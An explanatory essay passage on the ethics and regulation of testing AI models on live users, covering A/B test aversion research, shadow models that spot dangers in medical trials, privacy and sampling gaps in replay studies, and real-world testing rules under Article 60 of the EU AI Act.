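Random assignment gives everyone in the test the same chance of receiving the worse model, but the company still chooses whom to include. If it tests only on free accounts, people who can't afford a subscription take the risk and paying customers share the benefit. The test can also put people at risk who don't use the product. A pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a car that runs new software, and someone who receives an email from an AI agent may not know that a test is under way.

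### Testing people without asking them

Companies often run A/B tests without asking each user for permission, though many people dislike the idea. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this dislike, with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a leader who introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or ran an experiment to compare them, and then rated how appropriate the decision was, as Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* explains. Participants often approved of both policies but disapproved of the experiment. According to the paper's summary, quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, this happened even when there was no reason to prefer either policy and when all three decisions treated people unequally and at random.

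Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that the statistical analysis was flawed. They tested seven of the nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared when they corrected the analysis. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. An apparent aversion could arise if 20% of people object only to policy A and a different 20% object only to policy B. Each policy then has 80% approval, but 40% of people object to something in the experiment, even if nobody objects to experiments as such.

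Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, tested whether people object to experiments themselves or only to one of the policies being compared. They concluded that people can object to an experiment even when they approve of both policies. Some of the aversion therefore seems to be to experiments themselves, but a company that meets opposition to an A/B test should first check whether people dislike one of the models.

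Opinion studies can't settle whether such tests are ethical. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a set of slides for medical researchers, argues that health systems, businesses and governments are often ethically obliged to experiment, because they need to know the effects of what they do. A company that releases an untested update to everyone also exposes more people than one that tries it on 5% of them first. But this argument works only if the company would be justified in giving the candidate to everyone. Choosing people at random doesn't make it acceptable to expose them to a candidate that the company suspects is dangerous. The company can also ask for volunteers, though they may use the product differently from other people.

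Telling people about a test is less demanding than asking for their consent. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* points out that many trials of medical AI don't need consent because they count as minimal risk, and that patients may not notice AI's involvement. It argues that researchers should at least disclose the trial if it may affect clinical decisions. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families during their silent trial of the kidney model and found a gap in patients' knowledge of how the model would be used in their care.

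### When a silent model sees a danger

A silent model will sometimes detect a danger that the champion or a doctor has missed. Passing on the warning may protect the patient, but it also ends the blind comparison for that patient, because the doctor now knows the prediction. If the researchers withhold the warning, they may allow preventable harm.

Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues' *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026) measured how withholding readings and alerts from nurses can affect patients, though it tested monitoring devices rather than a predictive model. All 798 patients wore a wrist monitor after surgery. For about half of them, nurses could see the readings and received alerts. For the others, the researchers hid the readings, and nurses checked vital signs by hand every four hours. Over 48 hours, the median time with blood oxygen below 90% was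 71 minutes with visible readings and 104 minutes with hidden ones. Seven patients with hidden readings and four with visible readings died in hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The hidden monitors still raised an alarm in extreme cases, such as blood oxygen below 80% or a heart rate above 150. A patient with blood oxygen at 85% would have set off an alert in the visible group but not in the hidden one. The hospital's review board waived individual consent, partly because nobody was denied routine care. That defence is reasonable, since these patients might not otherwise have had continuous monitoring. But routine care seems a less obvious standard once a device has recorded a dangerous reading that someone could act on.

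Passing on every warning would cause other problems, because many are wrong. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (2023), Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues ran AI software on chest scans from a British hospital after radiologists had reported on them. The software flagged 330 possible missed findings, and specialists confirmed 63. For blood clots in the lungs, they confirmed only 6 of 52. The researchers had removed patients' identities, but one scientist kept a key so that the hospital could identify a patient and tell the clinical team if two senior radiologists confirmed a significant finding.

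A clot visible on the scan also confirms that the warning was right, whatever treatment the patient then receives. When doctors act on a prediction that a patient will deteriorate, researchers can report that patient separately but can't find out whether the patient would have deteriorated otherwise.

Trial protocols set other limits on when to intervene:

- Gunning, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, describe a study of software that looks for clots in the lungs. The team runs it on one year's scans retrospectively, when a warning would usually be too late to help. In the next year, radiologists can see its output, and the team intervenes only if they appear to have missed an unequivocal clot.
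- *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* sets a limit for each hospital in a double-blind trial. If the rate at which reports identify aneurysms and certain other conditions falls by more than 5% from the previous three months, the trial stops there while researchers look for the reason.

Chatbot developers can face the same dilemma. Suppose a user hints at suicide, the champion gives a cheerful answer, and the shadow candidate detects the danger. The company needs to decide beforehand which warnings a person will review, how quickly, and how to count those cases in the comparison. If the candidate processes its copies of conversations overnight, the warning may come too late.

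### Privacy and the people left out

Copying a request to an unreleased model is a further use of personal data, even if nobody acts on the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may not expect a second model to process the question or an engineer to compare the replies. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for this under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bhatia and colleagues relied on provisions for public-interest tasks and research. A company updating a commercial chatbot would usually need another basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's.

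Removing identities reduces the risk but can make it impossible to warn anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that in the British shadow evaluation described earlier, staff reviewed the lung cancer software's outputs only afterwards and all the data were anonymised. Without a key like the one Bhatia and colleagues kept, staff who found a missed tumour might not be able to tell whose it was. Conversations are harder to anonymise than scans because a user's job, town and illness may together identify them.

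Letting people refuse protects their privacy but makes the sample less representative. Gunning and colleagues leave out patients who have registered a national objection to research, and Bhatia and colleagues recorded 394 opt-outs against 6,207 participants. OpenAI's replay study had similar gaps, since it left out business customers and anyone who hadn't agreed to this use of their data. If such exclusions cover a share *e* of traffic, then

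overall rate = (1 − *e*) × rate among those included + *e* × rate among those excluded

Suppose the replay excludes 30% of conversations, and the candidate misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 included conversations and 40 of every 100,000 excluded ones. The overall rate is 19 per 100,000, nearly twice the rate the replay would measure. Replaying more of the included conversations would make the estimate of 10 more precise but would not bring it closer to 19.

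### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 60 already allowed such tests for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. In July 2026, lawmakers extended it to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the aim was to foster innovation. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

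A company that wants to test a high-risk system under Article 60 must meet these conditions, among others:

- The national authority has approved the testing plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants have given informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests can do without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the people involved.
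- Staff can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs.

A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for AI in products such as cars and aircraft. National rules must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but they need not include the one about reversing outputs. That condition would be hard to meet on the road, because a car's movements can't be undone.

The Act doesn't specify whether a shadow deployment counts as testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. A shadow run on live loan applications seems to fit, because the definition doesn't require anyone to act on the outputs. But the consent rules protect people who "participate", and an applicant whose form also goes to a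 shadow model may not be participating in any ordinary sense. The condition that outputs be reversible also suggests that lawmakers had in mind systems whose outputs take effect, though a shadow deployment would easily meet it.

Article 60 concerns tests before a system goes on the market, and the champion is already on the market, so it also matters whether the update counts as a new system. If the provider's original assessment planned for the change, the update may not need a new assessment, and there is less reason to treat the shadow run as a test of a new system. A bank replacing its credit model with a quite different one would be safer assuming that Article 60 applies, or asking the authority.

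Replaying stored requests on a developer's own machines looks more like laboratory testing, so the exemption probably covers it. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't high-risk, so Article 60's approval and consent rules don't apply to tests of them. If the requests contain personal data, the GDPR applies in all these cases. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR in a separate, wider Digital Omnibus, but negotiations on that package are expected to continue well into 2027, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.
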